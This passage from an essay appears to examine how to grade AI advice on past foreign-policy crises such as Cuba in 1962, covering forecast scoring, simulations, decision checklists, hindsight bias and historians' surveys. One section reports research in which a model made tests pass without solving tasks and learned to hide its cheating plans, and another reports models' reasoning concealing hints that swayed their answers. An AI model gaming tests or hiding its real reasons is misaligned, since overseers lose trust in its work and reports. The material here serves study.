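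The other term, p(1 − p), comes from luck, and it is large. Suppose each event in a series has a true chance of 60%, and one adviser always says 60% while another always says 80%. When the event happens, which is most of the time, the overconfident adviser gets the better score, 0.04 against 0.16. The careful adviser has the better average, 0.24 against 0.28, but the tester would need about 100 unrelated questions before that difference was twice its standard error. A hundred questions about Cuba would not be enough, because a peaceful ending would settle many of the answers together.

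A good Brier score also leaves much of the advice ungraded. The system might forecast Soviet behaviour accurately and still recommend something foolish because it gave too little weight to the lives at risk. Its advice may rest mainly on its estimate that an air strike had a 40% chance of leading to war, which nobody can check against an outcome because no strike took place. And if its training data covered the crisis, a good score may only show that it memorized what happened.

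### Rerunning a world, and subtracting the luck

Scoring a forecast about an option that nobody took requires rerunning the situation with that option chosen. IARPA, the research agency of the American intelligence services, used this approach in a programme called FOCUS (Forecasting Counterfactuals in Uncontrolled Settings). Its forecasters studied simulated histories from the strategy game Civilization V and estimated what would have happened if some condition had been different. The organisers could then make that change in the game, run it again and score the estimates.

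A tester could apply the same method to advice by running the recommended option and its rival many times each. If the recommended option succeeded in 70 of 100 runs and the rival in 50, the 20-point gap would be about three times its standard error. The tester would then have good evidence about which option was better, without needing to know which one a famous leader chose. But the evidence would be about the game, and a simulated ruler who attacks whenever his army is larger may be a poor guide to how Khrushchev would have acted.

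In a game with fully specified rules, a tester can remove much of the luck from the result of a single run. Poker researchers needed a way to do this because chance affects the game so much that matches between people and programs could last for days without a statistically significant winner. Neil Burch and colleagues solved much of this problem in *AIVAT* (2018). For each chance event in a hand, such as the turn of a card, their method estimates the value of the player's position after the card that fell, subtracts the average value over all the cards that could have fallen, and treats the difference as luck. Suppose a player wins $100 after a card that brought the estimated value of her position to $80, when the average over all possible cards was $10. The card accounted for $70 of luck, so she gets credit for $30.

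Because these corrections average to zero over all possible cards, they don't favour either player in the long run. This holds even if the value estimates are poor, although poor estimates remove less of the luck. The tester can also correct for the random choices of any player whose strategy they know. In no-limit poker, the method cut the number of hands needed for a statistical conclusion by a factor of more than ten.

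A tester can't directly make either of these repairs to historical decisions. On 27 October 1962 a Soviet missile brought down an American reconnaissance plane over Cuba and killed its pilot, Rudolf Anderson. To correct Kennedy's result for that event, a tester would need the probability that it would happen and a value for his position with and without it. The probability can be calculated for a deck of cards, but no document from 1962 gives it for the missile strike, and nobody can replay the week to find out. Without a simulator, a tester can use the historical record to score only the advice's forecasts about what did happen.

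Some researchers have used language models to simulate alternative histories. *War and Peace (WarAgent)* (2023) has models act as the countries in the world wars, then changes a country's circumstances or the event that triggered the war to see whether war still follows. The simulation gives outcomes for options that nobody took, but these show how the models behave, and there are no real outcomes to check whether the countries would have done the same. Reproducing the war that did happen is weak evidence that the simulation is accurate, because the models were trained on accounts of it.

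### How current tests manage without a right answer

Most published tests of strategic judgement in language models avoid grading by results. The *Critical Foreign Policy Decisions (CFPD)-Benchmark* states that it has no ground truth and measures preferences instead. Experts wrote 400 scenarios, 100 each on escalation, intervention, cooperation and alliances, with two or three possible responses to each. Changing the countries named in the scenarios produced 66,473 questions. Of the seven models tested, all from 2024 or earlier, Qwen2 72B, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3.1 8B recommended significantly more escalation than Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o. The models also tended to recommend less escalation and intervention to China and Russia than to the United States and Britain.

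Swapping the countries is a clever check, because a tester can find inconsistent advice without knowing which advice is right. The results still need interpretation, since Britain and China have different allies and armies, and good advice might differ between them. The escalation scale is too coarse to judge whether advice is sound. It draws on a dataset of military disputes and treats attacks, blockades, clashes and declarations of war all as escalation, so both Kennedy's blockade and the air strike would count.

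A model's answer may depend on how the tester phrased the question or ordered the options, or it may vary from run to run. To separate a model's lasting tendencies from these effects, *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) can pose each scenario with different states in the decision-maker's role and with extra framing sentences. A tester who grades advice on a past crisis would need the same precaution, because a grade for one reply to one wording may not show how the adviser generally performs.

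Other tests use human behaviour as the standard. *LLMs as Strategic Actors* (2026) ran six models through four crisis exercises that the New Lines Institute, a think tank, uses with graduate students in policy and business, and compared the models' decisions with human ones. *Strategic Coercion Within Alliances* (2026) simulates a dispute over Greenland and compares models' actions with those of governments in territorial disputes between 1945 and 2015, using a long-running dataset of international crises. These comparisons can reveal a model that is much more aggressive than people are, but not one that is wiser, because a recommendation better than the usual human choice would differ from the standard just as a worse one would.

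Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, got a clear result for every decision by inventing the crises. Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games, simultaneously choosing moves from options ranging from surrender to thermonuclear war. Every game had a winner, with 86% decided by knockout and the rest by the final balance of status between the two sides. No model ever chose accommodation or withdrawal. Under these rules, even a settlement like that of October 1962, in which both sides made concessions, would presumably count as a win for one side and a loss for the other.

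Each model played twelve games against the other two. Claude won eight, GPT-5.2 six and Gemini four. This ranking is weak evidence, because a player with an even chance in every game would win at least eight of twelve about one time in five. The ranking also depended on the scenario. Claude won all its games without a deadline but only a third of those with one, while GPT-5.2 won none without a deadline and three-quarters of those with one. Payne was mainly interested in how the models reason, and more games would help anyone who wanted to use the scores as grades. The code is public, so a tester could rerun each scenario hundreds of times. To represent accidents, the game also occasionally replaces a model's chosen move with a more escalatory one. The program sets the chance of this, so a tester could correct for that part of the luck much as the poker researchers do.

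No published test seems to give a model the file on a real past crisis, ask for a recommendation and grade how sound it was, as in the Cuban example. The five studies of real-world statecraft that Pozniak and Sania found deal with military decision aids, wargames, escalation, territorial disputes and ethics in international events. The closest work is simulations of the missile crisis that use what happened as the answer key. *From Script to Stage* scores its simulated leaders on how closely their actions at critical moments match those of the real governments, and on whether the crisis ends as it really did. Language software judges the resemblance. *Increasing AI Explainability by LLM Driven Standard Processes* (2025) has a model play the crisis as a branching game and compares its moves with a four-step sequence: a quarantine, Soviet defiance in public with willingness to negotiate in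 private, an exchange of assurances, and withdrawal of the missiles under verification. Another language model labels the steps. Of all the paths through the game, 93% ended in de-escalation.

The second project's simulation reaches peace in 93% of its paths, which the project presents as reliably reproducing how the Cuban missile crisis ended. But that figure may be a sign of a poor simulation. According to his aide Theodore Sorensen, Kennedy put the chance that the Soviets would go to war at between one in three and one in two. If he was anywhere near right, a faithful simulation would end in war far more often than this one does. Nobody knows whether he was right. But grading a simulation by whether it matches the actual ending rewards it for treating that ending as nearly certain, which is the mistake that Fischhoff called creeping determinism.

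## Grading by reasoning: checklists for how advice was reached

A tester who cannot grade advice by its results can still grade the reasoning behind it, even when the leader did not follow the advice, because the tester is judging the advice itself. But the tester needs a list of what good reasoning contains. The best-known list in the study of foreign policy comes from *Decision Making* (1977), by the psychologists Irving Janis and Leon Mann.

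### Seven defects, seven questions

The list grew out of Janis's work on groupthink, in which members of a close-knit group want so much to agree that they stop judging their options realistically. According to Esser (1998), in *Alive and Well after 25 Years*, Janis compared four American decisions that had ended in fiasco, including the Bay of Pigs invasion and the escalation in Vietnam, with two that he thought good, the Marshall Plan and the handling of the Cuban missile crisis. He therefore knew how these decisions had turned out when he worked out the signs of a defective one. He also used Kennedy's advisers in the missile crisis as a model of good practice, so a tester who applies his list to that crisis is partly grading advice by its resemblance to theirs.

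Janis and Mann were thinking of groups of officials, whose minutes and memoirs show what they discussed. Someone grading an AI system has only the case file and the reply, so the tester has to turn each defect into a question the grader can answer from those texts. For example, "poor information search" becomes a question about whether the adviser used the relevant documents and named the facts it still lacked.

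Here are two invented pieces of advice on the file as it stood on 20 October 1962. Advice A recommends a blockade:

> Blockade Cuba. The Navy can stop ships that carry weapons, and a blockade is less violent than bombing. The latest estimate is that the Russians will not force their ships through, so Khrushchev will have to back down and remove the missiles.

Advice B recommends an air strike:

> The aims are to get the missiles out, avoid nuclear war and hold Berlin. Washington could negotiate, blockade the island, bomb the missile sites or invade. A blockade is less violent than a strike, but it would leave the missiles in place while the Soviets finish the sites, so Washington should bomb them. The analysts doubt that Moscow would attack the United States in return, but they expect retaliation elsewhere and warn of miscalculation. They also judge that some missiles are operational, so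 one that survived might be fired. Before the raid, Washington should photograph every site again and ask the Air Force how many missiles it expects to miss. If any survive, it should bomb again the same day. If the Soviets move on Berlin, it should reinforce the city and offer talks.

The table lists the seven defects as *Beyond Fiasco* (Aldag and Fuller, 1993) reproduces them, with a question for each. A grader scores each question 2 for yes, 1 for partly and 0 for no.

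| Defect | Question for the grader | A | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incomplete survey of alternatives | Does the advice consider the main options in the file? | 1 | 2 |
| Incomplete survey of objectives | Does it state the aims and interests at stake, including those that conflict? | 1 | 1 |
| Failure to re-examine the preferred choice | Does it give the main risks of its own recommendation? | 0 | 2 |
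| Failure to re-examine rejected alternatives | Does it give the rejected options a second look? | 0 | 1 |
| Poor information search | Does it use the relevant documents and name the facts it lacks? | 0 | 2 |
| Selective bias in processing information | Does it report evidence against its recommendation as fairly as evidence for it? | 0 | 2 |
| Failure to develop contingency plans | Does it plan for the recommendation going wrong? | 0 | 2 |
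| **Total out of 14** | | **2** | **12** |

Advice A scores zero on evidence because it cites the reassuring estimate about Soviet ships but omits the analysts' warning that Moscow would press hard elsewhere to end a blockade. Advice B loses a mark on objectives because it never mentions the Cubans and Russians the raid would kill, and another mark because it doesn't address whether Kennedy could blockade first and bomb later.

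A tester using "blockade" as the answer key would have passed A and failed B. The rubric does the opposite, which seems right. A happens to recommend what Kennedy did, but an official who read it would learn almost nothing about the choice.

The totals depend on the assumption that the seven questions measure separate things, which is doubtful. Aldag and Fuller describe a 1989 study in which John Montanari and Gregory Moorhead built questionnaires for Janis's concepts and tried them on a sample of 61. Their factor analysis, which groups items whose scores rise and fall together, reduced the seven defects to three. If several questions pick up the same weakness, an adviser with that weakness loses marks for it several times. A sample of 61 is too small to determine the right number of questions, but a tester could run the same analysis on her own scores before adding them up.

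### Whether careful decisions turn out better

If the checklist measures soundness, decisions with fewer defects should turn out better on average. *Decision Making during International Crises* (Herek, Janis and Huth, 1987) tested this on 19 crises that American presidents faced between 1947 and 1973. The research team used historical accounts to score each crisis for the seven defects, and outside experts rated how the outcome had affected American vital interests and international conflict. Crises with more defects in the decision-making tended to end worse on both measures, with correlations a little above 0.6, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one.

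That relation is perhaps suspiciously strong, since one would expect luck to weaken it. If both ratings follow a bell curve, a correlation of 0.6 means that a decision with a better-than-average process has a better-than-average outcome about 70% of the time, compared with 30% for a decision with a worse-than-average process. A good result would then more than double the odds that the process had been good. With only 19 cases, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere between about 0.2 and 0.8.

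Schafer and Crichlow (2002), in *The process-outcome connection in foreign policy decision making*, repeated the exercise with 31 decisions made between 1975 and 1993. They surveyed 21 foreign policy experts about the outcomes and coded the process themselves after reading case studies. Group structure and information processing were each related to outcomes, for both national interests and the level of conflict.

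Schafer and Crichlow also considered whether some crises are simply harder, so that officials both skip steps and end up with worse results. They included the stress and time pressure of each situation, and found that these mattered very little to either the outcomes or the quality of information processing. This makes that rival explanation less likely, though a crisis can be hard in other ways.

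Outside government the evidence is weaker. Choi and Kim (1999), in *The Organizational Application of Groupthink and Its Limitations in Organizations*, studied 30 teams in organisations that faced an impending crisis. The symptoms of defective decision-making did not significantly predict team performance, and one group of groupthink symptoms was associated with better performance. With only 30 teams, the study could have missed a moderate effect, but its result is still a reason not to assume that a rubric built from presidential crises will predict success in other kinds of decision.

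### The dispute over October 1962

Welch (1989), in *Crisis Decision Making Reconsidered*, checked the 1987 study by Herek and colleagues against the Cuban missile crisis, its best-understood and best-documented case. He argued that the study had relied on sources that looked incomplete in light of new evidence, and he questioned both its conclusions and its criteria for a good process. Scholars were only beginning to get access to documents like the transcripts of meetings of Kennedy's advisers, which Welch and Blight introduced in *The Eleventh Hour of the Cuban Missile Crisis*.

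Herek, Janis and Huth (1989) rejected the criticism in *Quality of U.S. Decision Making during the Cuban Missile Crisis*, accusing Welch of "major errors" in the subtitle. One disputed case out of 19 would not by itself overturn a correlation of 0.6. Welch's objection matters more for the other 18, for which the researchers had poorer records. If their sources were misleading about the crisis that historians knew best, it is hard to be confident about the rest.

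The worry is about coding mistakes that lean one way, because random mistakes tend to weaken a correlation and so would not explain the result. Early accounts of a success often come from the people who take credit for it, and they are likely to describe careful deliberation. Dobbs, in *Why We Should Still Study the Cuban Missile Crisis*, notes that many accounts of the crisis are incomplete and that some scholars doubt its value as a model for presidents.

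The score for 1962 also depends on where the decision begins. Esser reports that Clark McCauley split the crisis into two decisions when he re-examined Janis's cases in 1989. Kennedy's group first decided, quickly, that it needed a tough military response, and McCauley thought that this decision did involve groupthink. Only the second decision, in which the group carefully considered what form the response should take and chose the blockade, fits Janis's picture of a group that avoided groupthink.

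Starting the assessment of Kennedy's decision a month earlier adds a defect. The New York Review of Books quotes McGeorge Bundy, his national security adviser, who later wrote that nobody in September 1962 thought about what to do if Moscow disregarded American warnings. Bundy called this a failure of foresight, and on Janis and Mann's list it is a failure to develop contingency plans. Yet he thought it made the decision of 20 October more impressive, since Kennedy had started four days earlier almost from nothing. A tester grading an AI system can avoid this ambiguity about when the decision began, because the case file has a date and the adviser answers one question.

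### Coders who knew the ending

The two studies of crises kept the coding of the process apart from the rating of the outcome, but everyone involved knew how the crises had ended. A 1975 experiment by the organisational psychologist Barry Staw, described in McElroy's *The Attribution Process and Organization Research* (1979), shows why this is a problem. Students worked together on a task for about 30 minutes. Staw then told some groups, chosen at random, that they had done well and others that they had done poorly. Members of the groups told they had done well described themselves, their colleagues and the group as a whole more favourably, although they had not done better.

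Staw criticized research that asks people to describe their team and then correlates the answers with its performance. He argued that people who know how their team performed infer from that what the team must have been like. Reports of good teamwork could then correlate with good results even where teamwork had made no difference.

McElroy, Chacko and Downey (1979), in *Attribution of the 'causes' of performance*, repeated the experiment with both established and newly formed groups. The invented results swayed members of established groups as much as members of new ones. This suggests that the effect doesn't arise only because strangers who have worked together for half an hour have little else to go on.

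Staw's subjects judged their own groups, whereas historians and graders judge other people's. A 1986 study by Richard Guzzo and colleagues, cited by Aldag and Fuller, found that people who learn of a bad outcome infer a bad process. In experiments, anaesthetists likewise judged identical care more harshly when the injury was permanent.

A rough calculation shows that this alone could produce a correlation as high as the one in the 1987 study. Suppose that process and outcome are unrelated and that half of all crises end badly. A coder finds each of the seven defects in 30% of the crises that ended well and 60% of those that ended badly, only because she knows how they ended. She will count an average of 2.1 defects after a good ending and 4.2 after a bad one. If the seven judgements are otherwise independent, the correlation between defects and bad outcomes is about 0.64.

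The 30-point shift is close to the one seen in the anaesthetists, but they gave a single overall verdict. Coders who answer specific questions from long histories may shift less, and a 10-point shift would produce a correlation of only about 0.27. Knowing the outcome could therefore account for all of the published relation or only a modest part of it. Neither study can show which, because all the coders knew what had happened.

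One way to reduce the problem is to code only what people said before the outcome was known. Philip Tetlock did something close to this in 1979, when he analysed the public statements of the leaders in Janis's cases. Aldag and Fuller report that leaders in the groupthink cases spoke more simplistically about the issues and more favourably about their own side, as the theory predicts. They were no more negative about their opponents, which the theory does not predict. The outcome of a crisis cannot influence a speech given during it, but the person who chose which crises counted as groupthink already knew how they had ended.

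AI advice on a past decision has a similar advantage. The AI writes its reply in the present from a dated file, so no later historian has tidied up the record of its reasoning. Knowing how the decision turned out can still sway the grader. A tester can limit this by listing the options, risks and documents that earn marks before anyone reads a reply, and can then run a two-ending comparison on the rubric to see whether the scores change.

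### How far trained raters agree

Two graders who do not know how a decision turned out may still judge the same advice differently. The most developed official rubric for this kind of writing is ICD 203, a directive from the Director of National Intelligence that sets nine standards for American intelligence analysts. The government adopted the standards after the attacks of September 2001 and the mistaken 2002 estimate of Iraq's weapons. Analysts must, for example, describe the quality of their sources, explain their uncertainty, separate evidence from assumptions and consider alternatives. Another standard requires accurate judgements, which a reader usually cannot check until the outcome is known, so even this process rubric partly grades outcomes.

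In *Better Together* (2019), Alexandru Marcoci and colleagues tested whether raters can apply these standards consistently. Fifteen raters used a rubric based on the directive to score 64 reports on hypothetical intelligence problems. They had general training and had practised together to calibrate their scores. Reliability was still poor for a single rater, but good to excellent for scores averaged over a group. The team recommended at least three raters for each report.

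If one rater has a reliability of 0.4, a standard formula puts the reliability of three raters' average at about 0.67, because their individual errors partly cancel out. Averaging does not reduce errors that all the raters share, such as those that come from knowing the outcome.

Marcoci's raters also had an easier job than someone grading advice on Cuba. They judged reports on invented problems, and the team expected real problems to be harder and more complex. On the 14-point rubric above, two careful graders could easily disagree by a point on several questions, such as whether one clause about the violence of bombing counts as considering an alternative. Those disagreements wouldn't erase the gap between 2 and 12, but they might erase one between 9 and 11, and most comparisons between two capable AI systems will probably be about that close.

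### Holding people to account for how they think

People also behave differently when they know in advance that they will be graded. Psychologists compare process accountability, where people expect to justify how they reached a judgement, with outcome accountability, where they expect others to judge them on whether they were right.

In 1996 Karen Siegel-Jacobs and Frank Yates reported two experiments in *Effects of Procedural and Outcome Accountability on Judgment Quality*. Asking people to answer for their procedure improved some aspects of their probability judgements, while asking them to answer for the result did not help and in some respects did harm. Somebody who expects questions about her method can do something useful at once, such as rereading the evidence, but the threat of a bad result makes her more anxious and gives her no guidance on what to do differently.

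A much larger experiment, which Welton Chang and colleagues published in 2017 as *Accountability and adaptive performance under uncertainty*, reached a different conclusion. They randomly assigned more than a thousand people in a ten-month forecasting tournament to answer for their process, their accuracy, both or neither. Forecasters who had to answer for anything did better than those who did not. Those who answered for accuracy beat those who answered for process, and their lead grew over time. But people in the process group shared knowledge that made others more accurate. Forecasters who answered for both were more accurate than the process group and better at sharing knowledge than the accuracy group.

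The tournament lasted long enough for forecasters to learn from many results, which a single experimental session does not allow. That probably explains much of the disagreement between the studies. When results come back often, people held accountable for accuracy can discover which of their habits work, including habits that no checklist mentions. Advisers on grave crises don't get that feedback. The tournament therefore supports scoring an adviser's forecasts when enough of them can be checked, and the 1996 experiments support grading the adviser's reasoning process when they can't.

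### Advice that fits the checklist

Surveying the alternatives and planning for failure usually takes officials hours, and a careless group is unlikely to bother, so a historian can learn something about a group from a full record of its deliberation. A language model can write the same text in seconds. It was trained on many management books and policy memoranda, and it can produce a section on risks whether or not those risks affected its recommendation.

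Advice A shows how easy this is. Suppose the system adds three sentences: "Alternatives include diplomacy, an air strike and an invasion. The main risk is Soviet retaliation, possibly in Berlin. If the blockade fails, the President should consider further measures." A strict reader would give these few marks, but a grader working through the questions one at a time could raise A from 2 marks to 5 or 6, even though the recommendation is the same and still rests on one reassuring estimate.

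The problem gets worse if developers train a model on the rubric. OpenAI researchers found something comparable in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior* (2025). Their model sometimes cheated on programming tasks, for example by making tests pass without solving the problem, and it often wrote down its plan to cheat in its reasoning before acting. When the researchers penalised such plans during training, the model learned to leave them out but kept cheating. Training on a rubric for advice could likewise raise scores without changing the recommendations.

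Questions about the particular file are harder to satisfy with stock phrases. The tester can ask whether the advice deals with the analysts' judgement that some missiles were already operational, rather than whether it mentions risks. She can also replace a question about contingency plans with one about what the President should do if a missile survives the raid, and "further measures" would get no credit as an answer. Such questions take longer to write, and hindsight can affect which facts the writer picks.

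A tester can also change the facts in the file and check whether the recommendation changes. For example, she can give the system one version in which most of the missiles are operational and another in which none will be ready for a month. If Advice B's recommendation to bomb really takes into account the danger of a surviving missile, it should be firmer when no missiles are ready and in doubt when most are. If the advice cites the danger in both versions but its conclusion and confidence stay the same, the passage about surviving missiles probably had no effect on the recommendation.

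### Stated reasons and actual reasons

Changing the file tests whether a model's stated reasons are faithful, meaning that they produced its answer. Most current work on faithfulness is about the chain of thought, the step-by-step text a model writes before its final reply.

*Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, published by Anthropic in 2025, tested whether models' written reasoning mentions what influenced their answers. The researchers gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint about the answer, such as a remark that a professor favoured one option. When the hint had evidently changed the answer, they checked whether the model's reasoning mentioned it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of these cases and DeepSeek's R1 in 39%. In the rest, the written reasoning presented the answer as if the model had reached it on other grounds.

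In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025), Iván Arcuschin and colleagues looked for the same fault without planting hints. They asked models pairs of questions, such as whether X is larger than Y and, separately, whether Y is larger than X. Models sometimes answered yes to both, with a plausible argument each time. This happened for about 13% of the pairs with GPT-4o-mini, a small model, and for well under 1% with the best reasoning models they tried. A tester can use the same method by asking in one session whether a blockade is better than an air strike, and in another whether an air strike is better than a blockade.

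These figures come from models that have since been replaced, and they measure one kind of failure on fairly simple questions. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, argued in 2025 that the figures give too bleak a picture. When its researchers made the clues so complicated that a model had to work through them in writing to use them, the written reasoning almost always showed that the model had used them. This is encouraging for crisis advice to the extent that the advice depends on long reasoning. It is less encouraging about simple influences, such as what the person asking wants to hear.

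Officials often reveal a preference in the way they ask for advice, and studies of human groups suggest that this does damage. *Antecedents of groupthink* (1996), which built on the 19 crises of the 1987 study, lists the lack of a tradition of impartial leadership among five conditions behind errors in handling information. In a 1977 experiment that Aldag and Fuller describe, student groups whose leaders pushed their own solution suggested fewer solutions and used fewer of the available facts. A tester can recreate this by adding to the case file a note that the President leans towards a strike. If the advice then moves towards a strike but its stated reasons cover only missiles and Berlin, those reasons are incomplete.

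How much this should lower the grade depends on what the grade is for. An official reading a single memorandum can judge its argument on the merits, because a correct analysis of the blockade is still correct even if the system wrote it after settling on an answer. But a test is usually meant to predict how the adviser will perform in the next crisis. Reasons that did not produce the recommendation are poor evidence of that, because the hidden influence that did produce it may lead to worse advice next time.

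### A careful case for a bad recommendation

Advice B scored 12 out of 14 and may still be bad advice. It names the danger that a surviving missile might be fired, so it earns both marks for risks, but it never says how likely that is or whether the strike is worth it. A simple model shows how much depends on this. Suppose that bombing is certain to remove the missiles and that a blockade fails to remove them with probability m. Let p be the chance of nuclear war after a strike and q the chance after a blockade. If nuclear war is 100 times as bad as leaving the missiles in Cuba, the strike is the better choice only when

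p − q < m ÷ 100

If the blockade has an even chance of failing, m is 0.5, and the strike is justified only if it adds no more than half a percentage point to the risk of nuclear war. Advice B lists avoiding nuclear war as one of its aims, but its remarks about surviving missiles and miscalculation suggest that the added risk is larger. The recommendation is therefore hard to reconcile with the adviser's own premises, and the seven questions do not reveal this.

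The gap exists because Janis built the list by studying fiascos to find sources of error. Aldag and Fuller object that a football team needs more than an absence of fumbles and interceptions to play well. An adviser can avoid all seven defects and still weigh its findings wrongly.

An eighth question, whether the recommendation follows from the aims, odds and values stated in the advice, can cover part of this. The tester has to ask the adviser for numbers, or at least ranges, on the few events that decide the matter, so that the grader can check the arithmetic. This also makes padding harder, since a system that adds a paragraph about nuclear risk must say how large the risk is, and a figure of 5% would contradict the advice to bomb.

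An adviser whose numbers are consistent but wrong can still pass the eighth question. If Advice B puts the added risk of war at one in a thousand, its conclusion follows. Somebody who knows the case then has to judge whether that estimate was reasonable on 20 October. Friedman and Zeckhauser suggest the balance of expert opinion as a useful guide when judging a leader's competence, but warn that widely shared opinions do not always rest on rigorous analysis. A tester could ask several specialists for their own estimates and, if these differ greatly from the adviser's, examine the advice more closely without automatically taking marks off. For a famous crisis, hindsight will affect the specialists' estimates too.

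## Whether historians agree on which decisions were sound

Graders can use a rubric to check whether advice covers the main options and whether its conclusion follows from its own estimates, but someone who knows the case still has to judge whether the recommendation was good for its time. For past foreign policy, testers will usually ask historians. Their verdict can serve as an answer key if they mostly agree, but if they don't, an adviser may lose marks only for taking the less popular side of an unsettled question.

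### Ten best and ten worst

In autumn 2023 the Council on Foreign Relations polled members of the Society for Historians of American Foreign Relations, the main scholarly society in the field, and it published the results in January 2026. According to the Council's *The Survey*, the organisers took 543 decisions from ten textbooks, cut them to the 164 that seemed most significant, and chose a final 120 with the help of twelve historians. The list ran from the Revolution to the end of Donald Trump's first term.

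Each respondent picked and ranked the ten decisions that "did the most to advance U.S. national interests and values", then the ten that did the most to harm them. Of the 360 members who completed the survey, 346 gave a usable list of best decisions and 331 a usable list of worst ones. These are some of the raw counts from the Council on Foreign Relations' *Survey Results*:

| Decision | Lists of best decisions | Lists of worst decisions |
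|---|---|---|
| Marshall Plan (1948) | 283 | 0 |
| Creation of the United Nations (1945) | 201 | 2 |
| Handling of the Cuban missile crisis (1962) | 80 | 5 |
| Truman Doctrine (1947) | 38 | 23 |
| NATO expansion (1994) | 28 | 41 |
| Recognition of Israel (1948) | 24 | 18 |
| Annexation of Texas (1845) | 12 | 12 |
| Overthrow of Mosaddegh (1953) | 1 | 160 |
| Invasion of Iraq (2003) | 4 | 275 |

No historian put the Marshall Plan, the American aid programme for Western Europe after the Second World War, among the ten worst decisions. Opinion on Iraq was almost as one-sided. But the historians who mentioned the annexation of Texas were evenly split, and more of them condemned NATO's expansion than praised it.

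Of the 120 decisions, 82 drew votes on both lists, but that count overstates the disagreement because the minority was often one or two people. Historians usually agreed on the decisions that many of them listed. Of the 76 decisions that drew at least 30 votes in all, only nine had a quarter or more of those votes on the smaller side: the Truman Doctrine, NATO expansion, the recognition of Israel, the Treaty of Versailles, the North American Free Trade Agreement, American neutrality in 1914, and the wars of 1812, 1846 and 1898.

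The raw counts are safer to use than the percentages the Council published beside them, because its totals conflict. The Council lists the Marshall Plan's 283 votes as 90.42% of responses, which implies 313 respondents. Its description of the method gives 346 usable lists, and the votes for best decisions add up to 3,640, enough for 364 lists of ten. The Marshall Plan therefore appeared on between 78% and 90% of the lists. The description also says that 111 decisions received at least one vote as a best decision, but the table shows 102. Two rows, on trade relations with China and the 1982 intervention in Lebanon, have points on the worst list but no votes. The contrast between Iraq and Texas holds despite these errors, but the results aren't precise enough to quote to two decimal places.

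The Council ranked the decisions by points, with ten for a respondent's top choice and one for the tenth. Historians who picked the 1778 alliance with France gave it 8.2 points on average, while those who picked the 1971–72 opening to China gave it 3.8. Respondents may have thought the French alliance far more important, or some may have entered their choices in date order, which would have given earlier decisions more points.

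### A question about results

The Council on Foreign Relations' *The Best and Worst Foreign Policy Decisions in U.S. History* (2026) presents the survey as a study of which decisions "have left the greatest legacies". The Council asked which decisions had done the most good or harm, so historians were judging outcomes. A historian who thought a decision reckless but lucky would have had to list it among the best. The experts in the crisis studies described earlier also rated outcomes, but those researchers scored the quality of the process separately, which the Council did not do.

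A list of ten also gives very little information about the other 110 decisions. Fewer than a quarter of the historians put the handling of the Cuban missile crisis among the ten best. The rest may have thought it the eleventh best, a lucky escape or a mistake, and their lists don't show which. Even the 80 who chose it were voting on the whole episode, including the secret bargain over the missiles in Turkey. They did not say whether a blockade was a sounder choice on 20 October than an air strike.

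Respondents probably also read the question differently. Mary Dudziak, a legal historian who advised on the survey, was sceptical at first. She explains in the Council on Foreign Relations' podcast transcript *The Best and Worst U.S. Foreign Policy Decisions* that everyone has different ideas about what makes a foreign policy action good or bad. James Lindsay, the political scientist who ran the survey, suspects that these historians care less about economics than other experts do. He would have put the Smoot-Hawley tariff of 1930 in or near the ten worst decisions, but only 57 of the historians listed it.

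### Agreement beyond chance

To use historians as graders, a tester needs to know how often two of them would give the same case the same verdict. The percentage of matching verdicts can mislead, because two people who guess will sometimes match. Cohen's kappa, a common measure of inter-rater agreement, corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce.

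Suppose two historians each judge the same 100 decisions.

| | Historian B: sound | Historian B: unsound |
|---|---|---|
| Historian A: sound | 70 | 10 |
| Historian A: unsound | 10 | 10 |

Suppose two historians grade the same 100 decisions, each calls 80 of them sound, and their grades match on 80. If they had assigned "sound" at that rate without reading anything, their grades would still match on 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68% of decisions. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, is therefore (0.80 − 0.68) ÷ (1 − 0.68) = 0.375, which most researchers would call only fair. If each historian had called half the decisions sound and their grades had still matched on 80, kappa would be 0.6. A tester who fills a test with celebrated successes will therefore see high raw agreement even if her graders can barely tell sound decisions from unsound ones.

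The Council did not publish individual lists, but the raw counts give a rough estimate of how much any two would overlap. Assuming 364 lists of ten, two historians chosen at random would have about 2.8 of their ten best decisions in common and 2.7 of their ten worst. Two people picking ten decisions blindly from 120 would share 0.8 on average. For each list, the historians would agree on whether a decision belonged about 88% of the time, mostly because both left it off. Kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, would be only about 0.2.

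That figure understates how much the historians agree, because a historian who leaves a decision out of her top ten has not called it bad. The raw counts show that historians seldom contradict one another about whether a prominent decision did good or harm. They agree much less about which decisions mattered most. A tester who wants a mark from 0 to 10 needs them to agree on how much good or harm a decision did, as well as on which of the two it did.

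Disagreement among historians makes an adviser's score a less accurate measure of its judgment. Suppose two historians agree on 80% of cases. If every case has a right answer, and the historians are equally accurate and make their mistakes independently, each must be right about 89% of the time, since 0.89² + 0.11² ≈ 0.80. If one of them writes the answer key, an adviser who is always right will score only about 89%. An adviser who is right 80% of the time will score about 73%, so a true gap of 20 points will appear as about 16. A score of 97% would suggest that the adviser had learned that historian's opinions, or the textbook verdicts behind them.

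Historians' mistakes may not be independent, since hindsight can mislead them all in the same direction. An answer key can therefore be wrong even when historians agree on it, though low agreement is enough to prove it unreliable.

### Ranking presidents

Political scientists have graded American presidents in much the way that testers might grade an adviser, with every expert rating every case. Rottinghaus and Vaughn (2024), in *Official Results of the 2024 Presidential Greatness Project Expert Survey*, asked scholars of the presidency to rate each president from 0 (failure) to 100 (great). They received 154 usable responses from the 525 people they invited. They also ranked the presidents separately by the respondents' party:

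| President | Rank among Republicans | Rank among Democrats |
|---|---|---|
| Abraham Lincoln | 2 | 1 |
| Harry Truman | 7 | 7 |
| James Buchanan | 45 | 44 |
| Ronald Reagan | 5 | 18 |
| Barack Obama | 15 | 6 |
| George W. Bush | 19 | 33 |
| Joe Biden | 30 | 13 |

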